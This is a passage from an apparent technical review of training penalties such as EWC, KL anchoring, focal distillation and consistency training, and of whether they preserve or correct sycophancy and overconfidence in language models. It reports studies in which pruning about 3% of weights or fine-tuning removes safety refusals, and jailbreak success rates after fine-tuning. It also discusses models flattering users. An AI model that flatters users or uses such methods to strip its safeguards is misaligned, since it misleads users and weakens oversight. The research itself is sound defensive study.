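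| (1, 1) | Honest behaviour | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Flattery | 0 | 1 |

The full matrix protects the honest behaviour and leaves the flattery free to change, but the diagonal penalty resists both changes equally. The diagonal penalty would be the same if the developer had used only the flattering examples, because EWC discards the two off-diagonal entries, the only ones that differ (they become −1). In this case, selecting the examples makes no difference to EWC, however good the judge.

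The developer can solve the problem by changing coordinates, describing the model by (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 instead. The importance weights are then 2 and 0, and a diagonal penalty works as well as the full one. A KL penalty on the honest examples would also leave the flattery free to change, because it penalizes only changes in the model's outputs on those examples.

The gradient term is less vulnerable. If the honest behaviour is already as good as it can be, the verified loss slopes only along (1, −1), and the gradient preserves that direction because it has a signed component for each parameter. Moving the anchor against the gradient would reduce the flattery without affecting the honest behaviour. This also requires the two parameters to have equal curvature. If a diagonal estimate gave one parameter four times the curvature of the other, the step would be shorter for that parameter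 and would disturb the honest behaviour too.

The two directions in this example are at right angles. If they were only 10 degrees apart, changing the flattery by the same amount without affecting the honest behaviour would require moving the parameters almost six times as far. A quadratic penalty computed at θ* might no longer be accurate at that distance. If the directions coincided, no change to these two parameters could alter one behaviour without altering the other.

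### Evidence from safety training

Most of the evidence about separate parameters comes from research on refusals and harmful responses. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried a change of coordinates like the one in the example. They recorded each layer's inputs on harmful requests followed by refusals, then rewrote the layer's weights in terms of the directions in which those inputs varied most. Before fine-tuning on a new task, they froze the rewritten weights that mattered most to the refusals.

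They tested a safety-trained Llama-2-7B with harmful requests, made directly or through three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The table shows how often the requests succeeded after fine-tuning.

| What they froze | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the ordinary weights | 34.0% |
| 50% of the ordinary weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the rewritten weights | 14.7% |

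Freezing a tenth of the weights in the new coordinates worked better than freezing half in the old ones. The advantage was much smaller in a test on the chat version of the same model, where the researchers used a similar measure of importance to choose which weights to freeze in the old coordinates. In that test, 9.2% of requests succeeded with weights frozen in the old coordinates and 6.9% with weights frozen in the new ones, but the model with weights frozen in the new coordinates scored 1.4 points lower on maths.

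Small groups of ordinary weights can also matter a great deal. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identified weights in Llama-2 chat models, about 3% of the total, that were important for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to more than 90%, while general ability fell only slightly.

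This suggests that refusals are separable, but when Wei and colleagues froze those weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model, the refusals withstood only minor changes. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism. A correctness-aware penalty could fail in the same way if it protected the weights behind honest answers but the model could still learn to produce flattery through a new pathway.

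Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that produce harmful responses once a jailbreak has succeeded. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a harmful response and kept the sign. The result estimates whether removing the weight would make the response less or more likely. The Fisher information squares the gradient, so it can't distinguish weights that support a behaviour from weights that suppress it.

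After excluding weights that ordinary tasks needed, the researchers removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters. The models then gave far fewer harmful responses, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. They kept most of their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about finance. The method could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, so a fault that depends on false beliefs might be harder to separate than one that depends on how a model responds to requests.

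The separation also seems to come from training. Orgad and colleagues found it mainly in models trained for safety, and it was stronger in larger models. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, it extended beyond refusals only once the model had been trained to prefer aligned responses to misaligned ones. Models may never have had such training against sycophancy if raters rewarded it along with helpful answers. The faults that most need a correctness-aware penalty could therefore be the ones a model has not learned to separate.

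There is also evidence against separability. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment training and took the main directions of the difference as a possible "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with an equally large part along random directions, this part of the maths update improved maths more, and this part of the harmful update did more harm.

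They also trained models on maths data mixed with 20% harmful responses and removed the same directions from the update. This reduced both the harm and the gain in maths. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make a model sensitive to training in general and have no special connection to safety.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because a few separable weights could exist within a model whose behaviours are mostly entangled. Ponkshe and colleagues tested broad directions taken from the whole effect of alignment training, while Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights by their effect on particular responses and excluded those needed elsewhere. EWC has no such exclusion step. To imitate one, a developer would need examples of both flattering and honest responses, and would have to look for weights that the flattering responses use and the honest ones do not.

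### Where sycophancy sits in a model

Researchers can locate some parts of a model that are involved in sycophancy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that gave up correct answers under pressure. Signs of this change were easiest to detect in the attention heads, and adjusting a few heads in the middle layers influenced it most effectively. Those heads attended especially to the user's expressions of doubt.

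Pandey found that silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on factual statements (69% before, 70% after). The heads therefore appear to help the model resist pressure without being essential to its knowledge. Pandey also used DPO to train two models against sycophancy. The rate fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while the internal signal that a statement was wrong stayed much the same. If this holds more widely, a penalty could protect that signal without preventing training from reducing sycophancy.

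But behaviours that use the same components can differ only in direction, as in the two-parameter example. When the models agreed with opinions that had no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but their output was nearly at right angles to the signal for factual errors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise, and shows that each can be strengthened or weakened separately. These are directions in a model's activity, so the weights that produce them may still overlap, and EWC's diagonal penalty might not distinguish between the behaviours.

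Small interventions can still have a large effect. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activity of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B. The model then corrected false premises in 36 of 50 new prompts, up from 22.

The results were more mixed when O'Brien and colleagues retrained about 3% of the neurons in part of Gemma-2-2B, froze the rest, and used a KL penalty to keep the outputs close to those of a clean model. The share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but it rose from 50% to 80% on politics. A judge that checked only language research and philosophy would have approved the change despite the large increase on politics.

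The location of a behaviour can also change. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) identified the neurons most responsible for safe behaviour and gradually switched them off while training the rest of the model to remain safe. After the neurons were restored, safe behaviour depended on them less. Developers may therefore be able to spread a good behaviour through a network, but a fault could also reappear outside the parameters they are monitoring.

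Springer and colleagues add that the sensitive directions rotate during training, so if a penalty relied on a separation measured at θ*, that separation would have to be remeasured as training continued.

### The case for a neutral penalty

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably prefer a penalty that makes no judgement about correctness, such as EWC. EWC is simple, and its main failing is predictable, since it tends to preserve the old model's faults along with its skills. A correctness-aware penalty can fail because the judge is wrong, the correction overshoots or the behaviours overlap. When the final model behaves badly, it may be hard to tell which of these was the cause.

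The alternative is to audit the model before anchoring it. The developer would test it for sycophancy and miscalibration, retrain it on verified examples, test it again and only then use it as the anchor for an ordinary penalty. People could look for any mistakes by the judge in the corrected model before later training built on it. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues keep the detection of sycophancy separate from its correction because a better detector does not necessarily produce a better correction.

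The evidence of entanglement is another reason to audit first. If honest and flattering answers depend on mostly the same parameters, a penalty is unlikely to preserve the honest answers while letting the flattering ones change. Retraining on prompts that elicit each kind of answer can adjust the shared parameters until the model handles both kinds of prompt correctly.

An audit still requires someone to judge what is correct, and it is just as circular if the original raters do it. It also finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and the neutral penalty will help preserve the rest. People who adapt another company's model may lack the verified examples or the computing power to correct it first.

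Auditing first also leaves the model's other behaviour unprotected during the correction. Retraining a sycophantic model could damage that behaviour, as the reversed colour rule did in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, so the developer might want an anchor at this stage too. The only anchor available then is the faulty model, and a neutral penalty would resist the correction along with the damage. A correctness-aware penalty would be most useful during the correction, while a neutral one may be good enough for later training that starts from the corrected model.

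## Methods that use judgements of correctness

Several existing methods use judgements of correctness in training, although most were designed for purposes other than correcting flattery or overconfidence. A correctness-aware penalty needs an outside judgement, a place to apply it, and behaviours that can be separated. None of these methods appears to supply all three.

### Choosing what to protect

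EWC included a crude test of competence from the start. In the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a penalty for a game only after the agent had experienced at least 20 million frames of it. Adding the penalty earlier would have kept the network close to weights that played the game like a beginner.

The 20-million-frame rule doesn't measure how well an agent plays, so EWC could protect the bad habits of an agent that had played badly for that long. The researchers could have required a minimum score instead, since every Atari game records one. The amount of training is an even poorer guide to skill in a language model, because a model trained for a long time on ratings that reward flattery gets a lot of practice at flattering people.

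Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a more direct judgement in *Act on What You See*, a robotics paper. They trained a navigation model with 7 billion parameters in two stages. The model first learned to leave more room for people than for objects. It then learned to slow down or stop before a collision, while EWC protected what it had learned in the first stage.

The judgement came from recordings of a robot on outdoor pavements. For each frame, the researchers calculated how close the robot came to any obstacle over the next second or so. If the distance stayed above 0.3 metres, the frame counted as safe. They computed EWC's importance weights from the safe frames only:

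F_i (safe) = average over safe frames of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

where L is the training loss. They then added further protections one at a time.

| Protection during the second stage | Near-collisions in 4,902 test frames | Accuracy at telling people from objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,593 | 74% |
| EWC on safe frames | 671 | 87% |
| The same, with middle layers frozen | 374 | 84% |
| The same, plus EWC for the person–object distinction | 334 | 93% |

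The anchor, which was the model after the first stage, had a serious fault. Its planned path came too close to an obstacle in 2,580 of the test frames. The second stage still corrected most of these errors under EWC, and the correction worked better with the penalty than without it. A penalty centred on a faulty model therefore does not necessarily block a correction, at least when the penalty's weights come from situations where the fault matters little.

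The full system also caused fewer new near-collisions. Among frames where the original model had kept its distance, it caused them in 3.6%, compared with 25.2% for a version without EWC. The version without EWC had almost the same total number of near-collisions as the one with no protection at all, so the frozen layers may account for some of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues did not compare these weights with weights computed from all the frames, so their results can't show whether selecting the safe frames made a difference. Their label also describes the recorded situation, not the model's behaviour, so a model can plan a bad path in a safe frame, and EWC would help preserve that error. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compute the weights from conversations in which the user makes no false claim. This would exclude flattery from the calculation, but parameters that produce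 both flattery and honest answers would still get large weights.

### Copying the old model only where it was right

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall but fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. Researchers call each such failure a negative flip. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for those patients, and the doctor doesn't know to check the predictions.

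To discourage such errors, they add a term to the loss:

total loss = L(x, y) + λ_c × [old model was right] × L(x, y)

L(x, y) is the new model's ordinary loss on input x with correct answer y. The bracket equals 1 if the old model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore includes an extra penalty for errors on inputs that the old model answered correctly, but no extra penalty for changing the old model's wrong answers.

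Ordinary retraining was poor at preserving correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. In the hospital test, a simple classifier ranked patients by risk more accurately after retraining, but kept only 40% of the answers it had got right before. With the added term, developers could often make an update more compatible without losing much performance, though high compatibility meant a larger loss.

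Training the new model to copy the old model's probabilities did worse than the extra loss in all three domains, whether it copied them on every example or only where the old model was right. Copying them on every example reproduces the old model's mistakes, and copying only the right answers still reproduces their confidence, which may be badly calibrated. For example, if the old model is 95% confident but right 60% of the time, the new model would learn that 95% confidence from every correct answer.

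Even the extra loss can preserve a fault if the model can't tell the claims it should agree with from those it shouldn't. Suppose the agreeing model from the earlier examples retrains on verified labels, 60% of which say "agree". The old model agreed with everything, so it was right on exactly those claims. With λ_c = 1, those claims count double, and the loss is lowest when the model agrees with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. The protection therefore makes the model agree 75% of the time instead of 60%, even though all the labels are correct.

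Yan and colleagues make the case against neutral anchoring explicitly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, observe that weight consolidation and distillation (training one model to copy another's outputs) keep a model close to a reference "regardless of whether they are correct or not". Their own method, focal distillation, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

Σ (α + β × [old model was right]) × ½ ‖new scores − old scores‖²

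The scores are the network's raw outputs for each class. The base weight α applies to every training example, and β adds weight to those the old model classified correctly.

They tested it by training the same kind of network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of all test images whose classification changed. The column for corrected mistakes is calculated from the networks' error rates and the share of images that went from right to wrong.

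| What the new model copies | α | β | Right answers lost | Mistakes corrected | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 6.44% | 6.39% | 30.29% |
| Only the old model's right answers | 0 | 1 | 5.25% | 3.97% | 31.52% |
| Everything equally | 1 | 0 | 3.90% | 3.02% | 31.12% |
| Everything, with six times the weight on right answers | 1 | 5 | 2.35% | 2.12% | 30.47% |

Focal distillation reduced the number of right answers lost by almost two thirds, but it reduced the number of mistakes corrected by about as much. The old model misclassified 30.24% of the images, and about 93% of those were still misclassified under focal distillation, compared with 79% without it. The version that copied only the old model's right answers, which seems closest to a correctness-aware penalty, preserved those answers least well. Yan and colleagues explain that a new model has to learn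 the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the right answers reliably.

Corrections were hard to make in this test because the second network had no better data or design than the first. When the new network was larger, focal distillation reduced the corrected mistakes by only about a quarter, from 9.3% of images to 6.8%. Too much emphasis on right answers also increased the share of them lost, which rose to 6.94% with β = 20, slightly more than with no copying.

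Focal distillation relies on the labels in the training data. If raters had labelled flattering answers as correct, the method would give those answers extra weight.

### Versions for language models

Updated language models also get some questions wrong that earlier versions got right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 1 with Llama 2 after fine-tuning both on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The two were almost equally accurate, at 72.7% and 72.9%, but Llama 2 got 10.3% of the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right.

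The method trains a further version of the new model, using both the old and new models as teachers. It pulls each word or piece of a word that this version predicts towards the new model's probabilities if the prediction is correct, and towards the old model's if it is wrong. On HellaSwag, this reduced the lost answers to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

The method judges only whether the model in training is correct, so it copies the old model even where both are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because users may have learned to cope with a model's familiar mistakes. It would be a drawback for flattery, because whenever the new model failed to correct a false claim, it would learn from the old model's flattering reply.

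The researchers also used a set of everyday reasoning questions to test a version that copied the old model only where it was right. It reduced lost answers by 20%, compared with 26% for copying the old model everywhere and 34% for their main method. This agrees with the results on ImageNet. The method depends on a competent old model. When the old model solved only 3.4% of a set of maths problems, copying it lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. The researchers acknowledge that their method might transfer the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

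Open-ended answers seldom come with a label, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, use preference signals instead. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the old model's response and the new one's. If the old response scores higher by more than a small margin, the training loss gains an extra term,

−γ log p(y|x)

where y is the old response and γ sets the strength. The extra term makes the old response more likely. For DPO, y is the response that raters preferred, and the term applies whenever the new model gives that response a lower probability than the old model did.

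Selective copying worked better here than in the other two studies. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the old model's summary to the new one's in 38.2% of cases after ordinary reinforcement learning. Applying the extra term to every example reduced this to 32.2%, and FlipGuard reduced it to 23.0%. As judged by GPT-4 Turbo, FlipGuard had the fewest losses to the old model in all eight combinations of dataset and training method. It also preserved some unrelated skills. DPO alone lowered one model's score on school maths from 39.9% to 5.5%, but with FlipGuard the score was 24.7%.

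But FlipGuard would undo a correction if its reward model preferred the flattering response to the truthful one. This could happen when the old model flattered a user and the new one gave a truthful answer, since agreement scored higher on some of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. The extra term would then restore the flattery. Zhu and colleagues judge their results by reward models and other language models, so their evaluation could miss this failure.

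Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to detect such losses without labels in pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and on code, measures of how much the outputs had changed, including KL divergence, more often added useful information. No measure was best on every task, and a large change in the outputs does not reliably indicate that an answer has become worse.

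All these studies count gains and losses separately, whereas a single accuracy score combines them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes the change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of answers that become right, L is the number that become wrong, and N is the total. If 10 answers in 100 become right and 10 become wrong, accuracy doesn't change. An experiment on anchoring and sycophancy needs both counts, since a strong penalty can reduce both gains and losses.

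A more cautious approach lets the system withhold answers but not change them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds an abstention rule to a model that answers questions about images. It sets the rule's threshold by checking how many originally correct answers the rule would suppress on held-out images. Such a rule could stop some flattering answers but could not replace them with honest ones.

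### Repairing the model alongside the anchor

Developers can also leave the penalty as it is and repair the model separately. Lee and colleagues did this for image classifiers in the 2023 version of their study. During training, they stored a small set of images with equal numbers from each class and, within each class, equal numbers in colour and in grey. After the last task, they retrained only the output layers on this set.

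After balancing, colour no longer helps to predict the class. If the last shared layer represents shape and colour separately, the retrained output layers can learn to ignore colour. The table shows the results for ten tasks with 2,000 stored images, or 20 per class. Bias is the flip rate described earlier.

| Training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
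| Fine-tuning | 19.49% | 47.44% | 51.96% | 30.42% |
| EWC | 35.57% | 49.30% | 46.65% | 28.49% |
| Learning without forgetting | 59.61% | 66.88% | 28.00% | 16.82% |

The repair helped every method and nearly erased the difference between EWC and plain fine-tuning, so most of EWC's final performance in this test came from the stored images. Those images retrain the network on old tasks as well as removing bias, and this retraining probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. But networks that had already replayed 2,000 stored images during training also improved, with bias falling from 25.5% to 17.6%. So extra memory alone seems unlikely to account for the whole reduction in bias.

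The repair had much less effect on faces. With EWC, the accuracy gap between men and women of the same age class fell from 36.3 to 32.7 points, a small change given that results varied by more than 11 points between runs.

Lee and colleagues got a larger reduction by combining EWC with Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group with many errors has little influence. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

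minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Here the groups would be old men, old women, young men and young women. The accuracy gap fell from 36.30 to 21.79 points, but average accuracy also fell, from 80.19% to 75.32%. The method also needed extra tuning, for which the researchers could use only the first three tasks.

The one-parameter example suggests why accuracy can suffer. If the groups are true claims and false claims, Group DRO moves the agreeing model to a 0.5 probability of agreement, where both groups have the same loss. The model then agrees with fewer false claims, but also with only half of the true ones. A larger model could do better by learning to distinguish true claims from false ones.

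Both methods need somebody to label the misleading feature. Lee and colleagues couldn't apply the balanced retraining to their watermark test because nobody had marked which training images had watermarks. For sycophancy, the labels could be fairly easy to get on factual questions, because researchers can write the user's opinion themselves and know whether it is right. They would be much harder to get for personal advice.

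The researchers also warn that the network's internal features may stay biased after the output layers improve. If EWC then anchored the shared layers while the network learned another task, it could preserve the bias again. Repairing only the last layer may be less suitable for a language model, because all of the model's behaviours share that layer.

### Loosening or moving the anchor where answers can be checked

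In reinforcement learning on maths and code, a program can check many of the answers, so developers have less reason to use a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *DAPO*. They trained a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters on maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The model solved 50% of the problems in a 2024 maths competition, although the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

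DAPO still limits how much each update can change the probabilities of the responses it learns from. The limit is relative to the recent version of the model that wrote those responses, so it slows training without pulling the model back to where it began.

According to the formula from Korbak and colleagues, training with the penalty and rewards of 1 and −1 can multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(2/β). A model that starts out right 5% of the time would reach only 28% with β = 1, but almost 100% with β = 0.1. Removing the penalty therefore makes the most difference when β is large or when the starting model is very unlikely to give the right answer.

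In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept the KL penalty but changed its reference model during training. They started from a small model that could already reason coherently, and they argue that the penalty keeps long training runs stable for such a model. However, as the model moves away from the reference, the penalty can dominate the loss and stop further learning. When performance on a separate set of problems stalled or fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients.

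In both methods, a checker's judgements affect training through the reward. The new reference in ProRL is a better anchor only if the reward has improved the model. The checker covers only the tasks in the training set. A model could get much better at maths but remain just as flattering about a user's poem, and each reset would make that flattery part of the new reference. Without any KL penalty, nothing would counteract the effect if the maths training happened to weaken the model's honesty or its refusals.

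A reward for correct answers can also make calibration worse. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another. If it samples its answers with those probabilities, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, which a KL penalty centred on the well-calibrated model would counteract. To correct overconfidence, the reward must depend on the model's stated or computed confidence as well as its answer.

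### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

A consistency check for sycophancy can also use the model's answer to a prompt without the user's opinion as a training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

They first ask the current model a plain question and record its response. They then add a cue, such as a statement that the user prefers a particular wrong answer, and train the model to give the recorded response to the new prompt. The loss is

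−log p_θ(y_clean | question with the cue)

where y_clean is the model's own response to the question without the cue. A second version compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts and penalises the squared difference.

Consistency training works like an anchor whose target comes from a different prompt. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time when asked neutrally and 95% of the time when the user believes it. An ordinary KL penalty would hold the second figure near 95%. Consistency training pulls it towards 10%, using the same earlier version of the model as its reference. The neutral prompt also sets the direction of the training, whereas in the earlier majority-vote example the target came from the flattering prompt itself.

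The table shows how often three of the models avoided the user's wrong suggestion. To check for lost ability, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without any cues.

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion, before | After | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

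Using the model's own answers was important. When the researchers used responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets, Gemini avoided the wrong suggestion less often than before, and its MMLU score fell to 66.4%. Training on activations reduced sycophancy about as well as training on responses.

Training achieved only part of the improvement possible for the smallest model. When the researchers copied its internal activations from the clean prompt into its processing of the flattering one, without any training, it avoided the suggestion 86% of the time. The information needed for a better answer was therefore already inside the model.

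The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. They used another judgement of correctness to filter their data, keeping examples where the original behaviour was safe. Consistency also can't correct overconfidence if the model is just as overconfident without the cue.

People also have to decide which cues are irrelevant. A user's unsupported opinion may deserve no weight, but a new measurement that the user cites may be a good reason for the model to change its answer. Too much training could teach the model to ignore both. The researchers saw a similar problem when they used the method against jailbreaks. In one test, the share of attacks on Gemini that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but in another, the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from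 98.1% to 73.1%.

### Using Fisher weights to remove a behaviour

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Some use the Fisher information, as EWC does. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) describes a method that adds random noise to a network's parameters to erase what it learned from the unwanted examples. The method computes the Fisher information on the examples to be kept and adds the most noise to the parameters for which it is smallest, which are also the ones EWC leaves most free to change.

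As the noise test on Atari suggests, noise in parameters with low Fisher weights could still damage skills that the developers meant to keep.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) compare two sets of weights in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. They compute F_i(forget) from the examples to remove and F_i(all) from the whole training set. If the first is more than α times the second, they shrink the parameter:

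new θ_i = θ_i × min(κ F_i(all) / F_i(forget), 1)

where κ controls how far it shrinks. The comparison is meant to spare parameters that matter generally, a safeguard that EWC lacks.

Suppose 5% of a model's training examples are flattering and one parameter controls only those. With the agreeing model's figures, the parameter's Fisher weight is 0.0475 on the flattering examples, 20 times its weight of about 0.0024 on the whole set. With α = 10 and κ = 1, the method divides the parameter by 20, reducing it from 2.94 to 0.15. EWC would use the same weight of 0.0475 to hold the parameter at 2.94. The Fisher weight measures how much the parameter matters to the flattery, and the developer decides whether to preserve or remove the flattery.

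The method depends on how accurately the judge picks out the examples to forget. If half of them were honest answers, the ratio would fall to 10, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the parameter would stay at 2.94. The method also has trouble with shared parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example, each parameter has the same diagonal weight for honesty as for flattery, so the ratio is 1 and the method would change neither parameter.

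Even a successful removal doesn't teach the model the right answer. Shrinking the parameter towards zero makes the model undecided, so at 0.15 it would agree with false claims 54% of the time. The developer would still have to train it on verified answers to make it correct the user.
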